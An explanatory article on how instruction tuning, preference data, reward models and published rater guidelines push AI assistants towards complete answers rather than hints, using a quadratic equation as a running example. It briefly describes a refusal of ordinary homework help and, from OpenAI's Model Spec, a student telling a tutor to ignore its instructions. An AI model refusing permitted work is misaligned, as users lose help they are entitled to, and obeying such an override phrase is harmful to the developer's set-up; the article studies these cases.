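# How helpfulness data and rater guidelines teach AI assistants to give complete answers

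## How assistants are trained from examples, comparisons and scores

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece, and becomes an assistant when its developers train it to answer requests. Students now bring their coursework to these assistants, which raises an old problem in tutoring. A tutor has to give enough help that the student doesn't get stuck, but not so much that the tutor does the work and the student learns little. Education researchers call this the assistance dilemma, a name from Koedinger and Aleven (2007). Assistants mostly give more help rather than less. In the one university course examined in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), over 95% of the replies to students explained an approach or solved the task outright. A common explanation is that developers train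 assistants to be "helpful", which has come to mean finishing the user's task in one reply.

Take a single request: "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0."

If a user asks for help solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a complete answer factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) and gives the solutions, x = 2 and x = 3. A guided reply holds back the solution and asks a question such as "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?" (They are −2 and −3, which lead to the same factors.) A refusal, such as "I can't help with homework problems", gives neither the solutions nor a way to find them.

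An engineer who needs the roots of an equation halfway through a longer calculation wants the complete answer, while a student the night before an algebra test may be better off with a guiding question. Both could type the same request, and the assistant couldn't tell from it which of them was asking.

### From continuing text to answering requests

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the resulting base model completes text and does not follow instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web.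 By the same logic, a base model given the quadratic might continue with exercise 2 of the worksheet, or with the roots if the request resembles the start of a solutions page.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers collect requests, pair each with an example answer (a demonstration) and train the model to imitate the answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but usually only the words of the answer count, not those of the request. If the demonstration for the quadratic is the factoring and the two roots, training makes that reply more likely. This stage doesn't compare it with the guided reply, which isn't among the examples.

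Later developers built on a recipe from OpenAI, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The team hired about 40 contractors and used demonstrations for roughly 13,000 requests to turn GPT-3, a base model, into the starting point for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Training sets have since grown, and Tülu 3, an open model whose training Lambert describes, used about a million examples, most of them written by other language models. The people or models that write the demonstrations determine what the assistant's answers look like at first.

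### Comparisons and the reward model

Judging an answer is easier than writing one, so in the next stage developers sample several replies to the same request and ask a judge to compare them. Each comparison of two replies gives a preference pair, which consists of the replies and a label for the better one. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 requests, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per request.

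Lambert points out that the winning reply need not be correct, since it only has to beat the alternatives shown. Likewise, a guided reply can be accurate, clear and pitched at the right level and still be labelled as the reply to avoid.

A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the judges' choices. It reads a request and a reply and puts out one number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices, developers mostly use a formula that statisticians Bradley and Terry devised for paired comparisons. If reply A has reward rA and reply B has reward rB, then

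P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

Suppose A is the complete answer to the quadratic, B is the guided reply, and 80% of judges prefer A (an invented figure). Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives exp(−(rA − rB)) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so the gap rA − rB is ln 4, about 1.39. This gap is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers A, which here are four to one.

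The reward model learns that gap by adjusting its scores to reduce a penalty. For each judgement, the penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. The average penalty is 0.69 at a gap of 0. At a gap of 3 it is 0.65, because the penalty is very large for the one judge in five who picked the hint. The average is lowest, at 0.50, when the gap is 1.39.

Because rewards sit on a single scale, the model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If 90% of judges would choose the guided reply over the refusal, the guided reply's reward is higher by ln 9, or 2.20. The complete answer's reward must then be 3.58 higher than the refusal's, and the formula predicts that 97% of judges would choose the complete answer over the refusal.

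The invented 80/20 split is ordinary for this kind of data. Two judges drawn at random from a population split that way would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The 73% is an average over all kinds of requests, though, so it doesn't show how often judges agree about hints.

The reward model gives each reply to this request a single score, which doesn't record why the judges disagreed. Perhaps the 80 judges out of 100 pictured the engineer and the other 20 pictured the student.

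### What training does with the gap

In the reinforcement learning stage, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. No human judges take part. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 unlabeled requests. Each round ends after the assistant writes one reply to one request and receives its score.

Left alone, this process would chase the reward model's mistakes along with its insights. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a setting, β (beta), for its strength. A large β keeps the assistant close to where it began, and a small β gives the reward more say. The best possible solution to this trade-off has a simple form when only two replies are in play:

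final odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((rA − rB) / β)

With the gap of ln 4, the multiplier is 4 raised to the power 1/β. If β is 1, an assistant that started out equally likely to give either reply ends up giving the complete answer 80% of the time, matching the share of judges who preferred it. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). At 0.1 the multiplier is 4¹⁰, a little over a million, and the assistant gives the complete answer 99.9999% of the time. The student who wanted a hint would almost never get one by default, even though only four judges in five preferred the complete answer.

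That is the theoretical optimum, and a real training run may not reach it, but the direction of the change matters more than the exact value. The reward model also scores answers in a similar way on requests that resemble the ones it was trained on, so training favours complete answers on other quadratics too, and probably on many other exercises.

The final odds also depend on the starting odds. Suppose instruction tuning has left an assistant that gives the complete answer 99 times out of 100, and the judges now prefer the *hint* by 80 to 20. With β at 1, the final odds are 99 divided by 4, or about 25 to 1 in favour of the complete answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme version of this effect "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments on two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. With β at 0.1, the judges' preference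 would easily prevail. But no setting of β can raise the probability of a reply that starts at zero, and demonstrations that contain only complete answers push the probability of hints towards zero.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name, a shortcut that many developers take. It uses the same preference pairs and the same Bradley–Terry formula but skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The solution above gives the best assistant's probabilities in terms of the rewards, so it can be rearranged to give the rewards in terms of the probabilities. A reply's reward is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the assistant has become to give it, plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. Training can then adjust the assistant directly to raise the likelihood of each pair's winner and lower that of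 the loser, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the assistant currently ranks the wrong way round. In practice, Lambert notes, both likelihoods often fall, but the loser's falls further.

The shortcut changes little in the quadratic example, because a pair in which the complete answer was preferred to the guided reply trains the assistant toward complete answers with or without it.

Recent training recipes add more stages and rounds. One addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores a reply automatically, for instance by checking its final answer against a known one. Leading companies keep most of how they combine these methods secret. Lambert writes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect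 it. Explanations of why a commercial assistant hands over answers therefore have to rely on published guidelines, open datasets, smaller experiments and the assistant's behaviour.

### The claim as a chain

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives the usual explanation for why assistants tend to answer in full: pretraining text largely goes from question to answer, and training on ratings of single replies penalises an assistant for withholding information or asking a question that helps only several turns later. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes models trained to respond directly to requests as inherently in tension with scaffolding, which is support that fits what a learner can almost do alone and shrinks as the learner improves. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) likewise attributes tutors' tendency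 to reveal solutions too early to general-purpose helpfulness.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. Macina and colleagues give the explanation as background to their own tutor and don't test it. Their paper and *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* also rely on the same 2024 report by Jurenka and colleagues.

Spelled out, the part of the explanation that concerns ratings is a chain:

1. Rater guidelines, the written instructions for judges, define help as finishing the user's task.
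2. Raters see one reply, without what the user does next.
3. The finished reply wins the comparison.
4. The model generalises this preference to students.

Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them could fail while the other three hold.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that "help the user solve their task". For the engineer, that means giving the roots of the equation. A student's task might be to finish the worksheet or to learn the method, and the phrase doesn't specify which. Only the detailed instructions given to raters can show whether anyone told them to consider the difference.

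According to Lambert, developers normally collect a preference only on the last reply of a conversation. Sometimes raters judge every reply, and the conversation then usually continues from the one they chose. Either way, raters label each reply before the user has acted on it. A rater judging a tutoring reply such as "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?" has to guess whether the student will find them.

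To find out whether raters prefer complete answers to hints or questions, we need to count which wins in pairs that contain both kinds of reply. Such pairs may be scarce. Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected were between replies from their own instruction-tuned models. If the demonstrations used to train such a model are all complete answers, it will seldom produce a hint for raters to reject. The assistant would then give solutions even though no rater had preferred them to a question. A dataset full of winning complete answers therefore isn't enough to tell whether the behaviour came from the demonstrations or from raters' preferences.

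A preference for complete answers learned from raters may not carry over to students. Models can apply their training to unfamiliar tasks. InstructGPT, for example, could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its training data. But the reward model reads the request together with the reply. Given enough comparisons in which the user mentions an exam next week and raters prefer a hint, it could learn to score hints higher for that user and complete answers higher for everyone else. Showing that the preference carries over therefore requires evidence about requests from learners. The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that changes the labels on those requests and keeps the rest of the training the same.

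## What rater guidelines mean by a helpful answer

Few rater guidelines are public, so it is hard to check whether they define help as finishing the user's task. Lambert describes them as intricate and full of corner cases, and says that a developer and a data company agree on them after signing a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, each published part of their instructions in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of what researchers have published since comes from open datasets and academic experiments, and much of the material from 2025 and 2026 is prompts for model judges rather than instructions for people.

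Published rater guidelines show how people defined "helpful", and the early versions give raters more room to count a hint as helpful than the usual explanation suggests.

### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues printed an excerpt of their instructions, which Lambert gives as the popular example of rater guidelines. Contractors read that a helpful output should "follow the user's intention" and help the user solve their task. Taken literally, this means the user solves the task, and a good hint would help them do it.

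The examples under the definition are more specific. Contractors had to credit an output for using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask "even if they mis-asked it", and asking for clarification if an instruction was "too confusing". They had to mark down answers that were long or rambling, or that assumed context the user hadn't given.

The clarification example doesn't cover a tutor's question. "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" isn't confusing, and the assistant can solve it without asking the user which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5. A contractor who credited the guided reply under this clause would be reading it too broadly.

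The clause about context also counts against giving a hint, though less directly. Its example is an email reply, which shouldn't make up an excuse for the user and propose next weekend instead. A reply that treats the user as a student makes a similar assumption, as does one that treats the user as an engineer, but a reply that just gives the two roots doesn't seem to assume anything.

On the other hand, a contractor could argue that a student who types "solve" means "show me how to solve", and that the clause about mis-asked questions covers this. The warning about long answers supports neither reading, because it counts against a page of background on factoring whether or not the roots appear at the end.

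For borderline cases, contractors had to answer the question "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help with the task. People who contact a customer assistant usually want their problem dealt with. If the instructions had named a tutor instead, the same contractors might have chosen differently, but nobody seems to have tested that change on its own.

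The excerpt is from the instructions for the final evaluations, in which raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. When labeling training data, contractors put helpfulness first, and their instructions changed during the project.

The difference doesn't matter when raters compare a correct solution with an accurate hint, since both are truthful and harmless and they differ only in helpfulness. It could matter when the complete answer is wrong. Suppose one reply wrongly gives the roots as −2 and −3 and the other is the guiding question. A final evaluator should prefer the accurate question, because the exception for much more helpful outputs applies only when they are only slightly less truthful. A contractor labelling training data, who put helpfulness first, had less reason to treat the error as decisive. The published wording therefore probably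 favors hints more than the wording used for the training labels.

Ouyang and colleagues also picked contractors partly by how often their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The researchers' views on hints could therefore affect the labels without appearing in the instructions.

### Raters in the user's place

Several guidelines let raters decide what "helpful" means. Lambert (2023) wrote *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, a short document for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Raters compared two replies on a scale from 1 to 8, and "helpful" meant "whatever answer you personally find more useful". The instructions in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) go further. Raters used whatever criteria they thought important, imagined that they had sent the request themselves, and scored each reply by how happy they would be to receive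 it. They were also told that the request should usually make clear what the chatbot should do. The quadratic request doesn't make this clear, because the engineer and the student type the same words.

Anthropic took a similar approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It largely let crowdworkers define helpfulness by their own intuitions, hoping that varied data would make up for lighter quality control. Its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

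Under instructions like these, what counts as helpful depends on who the raters are. Of the 28 regular Anthropic crowdworkers who answered a survey, 26 were 25 or older and 20 had a degree, so few were likely to be studying for an algebra test. When raters imagine sending the quadratic, they probably imagine wanting the roots or testing whether the chatbot can find them.

A teacher could follow the same instructions correctly and still prefer a hint to a complete answer every time, so the guidelines don't define help as finishing the task.

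Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample document from a company that supplies raters, starts from a similar point. Its stated purpose is to find out which replies people prefer to see, and why.

### Two meanings of "complete"

The Hugging Face document contains two phrases that are easy to misread as evidence against hints.

Raters had to look for "complete responses with no hanging or incomplete words", meaning responses that aren't cut off. Models sometimes stop in the middle of a sentence, for instance because they reach a length limit. A solution to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 that ends at "x = 2 and x =" fails this test. A reply that only asks "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?" passes, because the clause doesn't address whether a reply fully solves the problem.

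Raters also had to watch for replies that turn into a conversation between the AI and a human when the user hadn't requested one. This probably describes a fault of weakly trained models, which write both speakers' lines. A model that has learned to continue text can solve a quadratic, invent the user's thanks and next exercise, and then solve that too. The rule probably doesn't forbid asking the user questions, since a guided reply asks one question and stops so the user can answer it.

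The other fault on that short list is more like the hint. Raters had to be wary of a reply that only says the assistant can do what was asked, such as "Sure, I can solve quadratic equations." The guided reply contains the key step of the method, but a hurried rater might still group the two together because neither gives the roots.

Lambert notes that the document draws partly on OpenAI's public guidelines, so the two aren't independent evidence of how developers think about help.

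### Completeness as a score

In the more detailed guidelines, "complete" does mean fully solved. The fullest recent example is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), in which the chip company NVIDIA released over 40,000 comparisons along with its instructions for raters. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science and mathematics needed a degree in a relevant subject, but not teaching experience.

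Raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. To score 5 for correctness and completeness, a reply to a user who wants something done must leave the task "completely done and addressed". A reply scores 4 if the task is "mostly successfully attempted", 3 for moderate success and 2 for a small amount of success. Raters also ticked boxes for faults such as missing key information, missing a specific requirement or refusing without good cause. The clause about the task being completely done also appears in *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset.

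A reply scores 1 if it doesn't attempt the task "for no good reason". A rater could decide that teaching is a good reason, but the instructions contain no such example, and scores of 2 to 4 depend only on how much of the task the reply finishes.

The scale for overall helpfulness is looser. A perfect reply is "completely aligned with the spirit" of the request, "acts on the user's request accurately" and gets to the point. If the assistant can't or shouldn't carry out a request, a helpful reply can explain why instead. A developer that didn't want its assistant to do homework could use that exception, but Wang and colleagues don't mention schoolwork, even in their eleven-entry list of tasks to skip, which includes requests for medical advice, song lyrics and essays over 2,000 words.

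When raters compared the two replies, they considered overall helpfulness first and completeness second, giving priority to the reply that "best fulfills all asks from the prompt". If only one reply followed all the instructions, they had to rate it "much better", the strongest label. If they thought the replies were tied, they had to slightly prefer the shorter one. This rule could favor a one-line hint over the solution only if the rater already thought the two were equally good.

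The raters' explanations suggest that this emphasis had some effect. In the science and mathematics part of the data, 62.4% of the explanations contained at least one word from a list related to correctness, such as "accurate", "complete" or "missing". Because the list covers both wrong and unfinished answers, this figure doesn't show how often an unfinished answer was the problem.

Filtering ratings after they are collected can make a majority view look stronger than it was. Wang and colleagues had three to five raters judge each comparison, kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. They reasoned that such disagreement meant the task was too subjective or the raters had missed something.

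In the invented case where 80% of raters prefer the complete answer to the hint, assume every rater marks the preferred reply as simply "better", two steps from the middle. With three raters, any split puts two ratings four steps apart, and the pair is dropped. About half the pairs remain, and the complete answer wins 98% of them. With five raters, at least three always agree and the others count as outliers, so the complete answer wins 94% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 94% gives a reward gap of 2.79, about twice the gap for 80%.

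*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), an open dataset that volunteers wrote and ranked, also merges several people's rankings into one consensus. With three rankers and the same 80/20 split, the complete answer would come out ahead in 90% of pairs. Under its rules, volunteers rank replies by how well they satisfy the user's request, and the quality scale puts factual accuracy and helpfulness first. Volunteers who wrote replies also saw a progress bar that encouraged longer messages. The bar would have made a one-line hint look unfinished to its writer, though a longer reply isn't necessarily more complete. Instructions for people who write demonstrations can also be very brief. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models, the writers had to produce replies that were "informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless". A good hint could meet all of those except perhaps "informative".

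Developers who use model judges have to put a definition of helpfulness into the prompt. *UltraFeedback* (2023) has OpenAI's GPT-4 score how well replies follow instructions, with the top score of 5 for a reply that "meets all requirements". *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses almost the same wording. One judge prompt in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) defines helpfulness as "task utility" and lists completeness as part of it, and a reply that misses key steps scores below 2 out of 4. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat assistants, includes "level of detail" as a quality to weigh, and a worked solution has more detail than a question even if the question teaches better.

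*UltraFeedback* uses the word "educational" in a principle that the assistant's information should be "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful". This principle describes what the assistant should write and isn't part of the template for scoring how well a reply follows instructions.

Other definitions are much less detailed. Crowdworkers in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) earned one cent per comparison and judged helpfulness by how "directly and correctly" a reply addressed the question. The word "directly" counts against a reply that only gives a hint. In *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), the model judge picks the reply that "is more helpful" without being given a definition, so its choice depends on what it has already learned about helpfulness.

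Vague definitions also cause problems. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists them as a common failure because raters who share the same values can still disagree about what "helpful" means. It recommends breaking broad criteria into specific ones, such as "accurate," "complete," and "clearly written". These criteria suit most requests, but for a student's exercise they would settle the disagreement between the engineer's rater and the student's rater in the engineer's favour. A specific guideline for tutoring could just as well include "leaves the learner something to do" as a criterion.

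### Which questions count as help

Anthropic's instructions are the most favourable to a reply that doesn't solve anything yet. Crowdworkers had to ask themselves whether a reply was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help them directly, or to draw out information that would make it easier to help them later in the conversation. At every turn they chose between two replies and continued with the one they picked, so a crowdworker who chose a question then answered it.

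The same passage limits which questions deserve credit. If the user wants something practical, the assistant should give a concise response and not "prolong the interaction with irrelevant questions". The detailed instructions give the example of a user who has a cat, has just brought home a dog and wants the two to get along. One possible reply calls the pets cute and asks for a fuller description. This reply is rated lower as indirect, since the assistant doesn't need the description to begin helping. The best reply recommends introducing the animals slowly and giving each its own safe place.

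This wording has travelled. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses it nearly word for word as a prompt for a model judge.

Wang and colleagues' raters were also told that a clarifying question is sometimes better than an attempt at the task. They judged only the last reply but could assume that the conversation might continue. When a request was ambiguous, they generally had to prefer the reply that dealt with the ambiguity, but they couldn't mark a reply down for ignoring an ambiguity if it followed a natural reading of the request. For example, the natural reading of "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" is a request for both roots.

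All of these clauses concern questions whose answers the assistant doesn't know, such as "Is this for a class, or do you just need the roots?" Under Anthropic's wording, a crowdworker could fairly prefer that question to a solution. When the assistant asks a question as a tutor, it already knows that the roots are −2 and −3 and wants the student to work them out. The passages about clarification don't cover that purpose. A crowdworker might still credit the question, because Anthropic also wanted the assistant to help as a friend or subject expert would, and some friends would give a hint.

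Even researchers who set out to make assistants ask more questions have mostly meant clarifying questions. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) contains a prompt for scoring how interactive an assistant is, and its example of low interactivity is an assistant that "provides a complete solution without asking for clarification". This reverses the usual ranking, but the prompt scores interactivity, not helpfulness, and the questions it rewards are about the user's needs and intent. *CollabLLM* (2025), a paper about turning assistants into collaborators, contains a prompt that still scores helpfulness by whether the reply fits the user's intent, gives "sufficient information" and is clear.

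Anthropic's suggested ideas for helpfulness conversations don't include learning a skill either. A message to its regular crowdworkers listed six ideas, such as rewriting a text in another style, answering questions about a long document and writing something paragraph by paragraph. The only request for teaching in the message is about sword fighting, and it appears among the ways to fool the AI.

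### The wordings side by side

| Instructions | What a helpful reply does | Is completeness named? | When a question counts as help | The user's learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluations | Follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task | No | If the instruction is too confusing | Not mentioned |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Makes a thoughtful, honest attempt to help, now or later in the conversation | No | If the answer makes later help easier | Not mentioned |
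| *OpenAssistant Conversations*, ranking rules and quality scale | Best satisfies the user's request | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Lambert, for Hugging Face | Is the one the rater personally finds more useful | Only as "not cut off" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *Llama 2*, for writers of demonstrations | Is informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
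| *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* | Would make the rater happy as the user | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *UltraFeedback* and *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instruction-following prompts | Fully matches the request | Yes, as meeting all requirements | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *CollabLLM*, helpfulness prompt | Fits the user's intent, is useful and is clear | Partly, as sufficient information | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
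| *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* | Helps the user achieve their goal | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Wang and colleagues | Acts on the request accurately, in its spirit | Yes, as the task being completely done | If clarifying is better than attempting the task | Not mentioned |
| *DiscoverLLM*, interactivity prompt | Not defined (the score is for interactivity) | Only as a mark of low interactivity | If it clarifies the user's needs | Not mentioned |

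### The three replies under these instructions

Suppose the request is just "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" and the rater compares the complete answer, the guided reply and the refusal.

Under Wang and colleagues' instructions, the complete answer gets a 5 for completeness. The guided reply contains a correct step but leaves most of the task undone, so it probably gets a 2, with ticks for missing information and a missed requirement. The refusal gets a 1 and a tick for refusing without good cause, unless the rater believes the assistant isn't supposed to do homework. The rater should then mark the complete answer "much better" than either of the others. The prompts that score for meeting all requirements give the same ranking.

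The 2022 instructions from OpenAI and Anthropic also favor giving the roots, but less strongly. An OpenAI contractor who imagines a customer assistant answering will most likely pick the roots, and an Anthropic crowdworker who treats the equation as a practical request will want a concise solution. Under the Hugging Face instructions, the choice depends on the rater's taste. Under almost all the guidelines, raters should prefer the guided reply to the refusal, since it gives even those who want the roots a way to find them.

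If the request is changed to "Give me a hint for solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0", the guiding question completes the task and the full solution does not follow the instruction. Wang and colleagues' raters should now call the guiding question "much better" because it does what the user asked, which is also why they preferred the solution before. These guidelines favour complete solutions only because most users who bring an exercise ask for it to be solved, or seem to.

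It is hard to judge which answer is more helpful when a student mentions a reason to learn but still asks for the solution, as in "I have an algebra test tomorrow. Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0." The test is part of the request, so a rater can consider it without inventing context. OpenAI's phrase about the user's intention and Wang and colleagues' phrase about the spirit of the request both give that rater grounds to prefer a hint. A rater who reads "solve" as the task and wants it completely done has equally good grounds to prefer the roots. The instructions don't rank the two readings or mention that a solved exercise can leave a student unprepared. Developers who have a view on this tend to put it in separate documents about how their assistants should behave.

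Raters in that position rarely have to choose between bare roots and a bare hint, because a reply can factor the equation, explain why −2 and −3 are the right numbers and give both solutions. Wang and colleagues' raters generally had to prefer replies with "relevant additional explanations" that made them clearer, so this reply would beat the bare roots. It would also beat the guiding question because it completes the task, though this means the assistant has done the student's exercise.

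## How developers' behaviour documents treat users who want to learn

Since 2024, OpenAI has published its Model Spec and Anthropic has published Claude's constitution, which set out how their assistants should behave. These documents cover what a user might want beyond the request itself in more depth than the rater guidelines do. Both are written mainly for the assistant, but a developer can also give the text to a model judge and ask which of two replies fits it better. Both allow a hint when there is a sign that the user wants to learn, but otherwise favour the complete answer.

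### OpenAI's tutor

The October 27 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains an example very close to the quadratic. An app developer has told the assistant to act as a math tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student and to give hints one step at a time instead of the solution. The student has to find the dimensions of a garden that is 3 meters longer than it is wide and covers 40 square meters, which means solving w² + 3w − 40 = 0. The student tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant offers to work through it together and asks how to turn the description into an equation. OpenAI marks a reply that starts solving for the width as a violation.

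The same tutor already appears in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the announcement of the first version, where it illustrates a conflict between a developer and a user. The Spec gives the most authority to OpenAI's fixed rules, followed by its system messages, developers, users, and finally guidelines that context can override. The tutor holds back the solution because the developer outranks the student. Without the developer's message, the tutor would follow the student's request for a solution. Students who type an exercise straight into ChatGPT usually have no developer asking for hints.

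In another OpenAI example, a user asks the assistant to solve x + y = 7 and x − y = 1, and the approved reply works through the steps to x = 4 and y = 3 and then checks the solution. The example is about avoiding calculation errors rather than how to treat homework, but it does show what OpenAI considers a good reply to "solve this" when it doesn't have a student in mind.

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, on topics such as self-harm, dangerous activities and when to involve parents. The August 2026 update covered unsupported premises and teenagers' relationships with the assistant, and it removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before they answer. Neither summary mentions tutoring or homework, though both updates included smaller edits that OpenAI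 didn't list. The equations example may have been removed, since its middling reply shows the assistant making a mistake and correcting it in front of the user.

### What the user wants in the long run

A different passage of the Spec better supports giving a student a hint. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that every user's long-term goals "include learning, self-improvement, and truth-seeking", whether or not they mention a test. If a conversation seems to be heading away from those goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect what the user decides.

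In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who plans to quit tomorrow asks for a resignation letter. The assistant remembers that the user wants a stable income and is saving for a home, so it holds off on the letter and suggests alternatives. OpenAI marks the reply that simply writes the letter as a violation.

It is unclear how far this applies to an exercise, because the user with the letter had told the assistant about the savings, while most people who send an equation give no such background. In the same passage, OpenAI wants the assistant to simply help with the task in most situations. It also gives the passage the lowest level of authority, and elsewhere forbids the assistant from independently pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require.

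OpenAI describes the assistant as a "conscientious employee" who may politely push back but leaves the final decision to the user. The contractors who rated replies for InstructGPT imagined a customer assistant. Most people would expect either one to solve a quadratic equation when asked, and would be surprised to be asked about its factors instead.

An assistant that decides to teach should say so. OpenAI warns that a lack of transparency can make users feel steered towards a "hidden agenda". A reply such as "Here's a first step, and I can give you the roots if you'd rather" avoids the problem, because the user can choose the answer instead.

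### Asking before answering

The assistant could also ask, "Is this for a class?" OpenAI wants it to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Usually it should attempt the task and tell the user what it assumed. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should list the ones in New York and offer to switch if they meant another Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", it should ask which team they mean, unless it already knows which one they follow.

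Where possible, OpenAI wants the assistant to ask a clarifying question and start answering at the same time. This works for Rochester, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but not for an exercise, because a student who has read x = 2 and x = 3 can no longer find them unaided. OpenAI tells the assistant to take extra care with actions it can't undo, but its examples are things like deleting files and sending emails. Spoiling an exercise does much less harm, especially if the worksheet has ten more.

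The rule can be written as a small calculation. Suppose a question costs every user one unit of annoyance, an unwanted complete answer costs a learner L units, and a share p of the people who send the equation are learners. Asking is worthwhile only if

p × L > 1

If one sender in ten is a learner, asking first is worthwhile only if spoiling the exercise is more than ten times as bad as an extra question. If half are learners, it need only be more than twice as bad. OpenAI gives no figure for the probability that a sender is a learner (p) or for the harm of spoiling the exercise (L). But the assistant can improve its estimate of p during a conversation, since someone who has sent five textbook equations in a row is probably not checking a calculation at work.

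### Anthropic and reliance

*Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), Anthropic's current behaviour document, deals more directly with people who depend on the assistant to do things for them. It relies more on explanation than on rules. Claude should attend to what the user immediately wants, the goals behind the request, the user's right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing.

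Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would "endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and then there is nothing wrong with Claude writing it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in their interest.

When a student writes "I want to be able to do these myself," Claude has a reason to hold back an equation's roots, so schoolwork doesn't need its own rule. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against paternalism and unrequested lectures, so Claude shouldn't assume that everyone who sends an equation wants to learn how to solve it.

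OpenAI's section on users' ties to the wider world, added in October 2025, deals mostly with emotional reliance, such as a user starting to see the assistant as a companion. It also includes the general aim of helping users manage on their own. That aim could be stretched to cover learning algebra, but the section's examples are about loneliness, friendships and breakups.

### The finished task or the considered judgement

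The guidelines that score completeness measure help by how much of the request the reply finishes. Under reflective endorsement, a reply helps if the user would approve of having received it after learning its effects and having time to think about them.

The two measures agree for most requests. They differ when the user needs the practice more than the result, as with a worksheet whose answers the teacher already has. Even then, a hint doesn't always score higher than a full answer on the reflective measure, because a student with three other assignments due might think it over carefully and still want the solution.

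Nobody can observe what a user would think on reflection, so the assistant and anyone who rates its replies have to guess. A teacher who guesses may choose what a teacher would want rather than what the user would. Askell and Carlsmith limit the guesswork by looking for a stated wish or a reasonable inference, and OpenAI does so by letting the user overrule the assistant.

Suppose three people send "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0".

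The first user says they are checking a builder's bill for a small rectangular patio, which lists 6 square meters of paving and 10 meters of edging. If those figures are right, the patio's sides add up to 5 meters and multiply to 6 square meters, so they are the roots of the equation, 2 and 3 meters, and the bill is consistent. This user wants the roots and would still want them on reflection, so both documents support giving the complete answer instead of a hint, which would be a nuisance.

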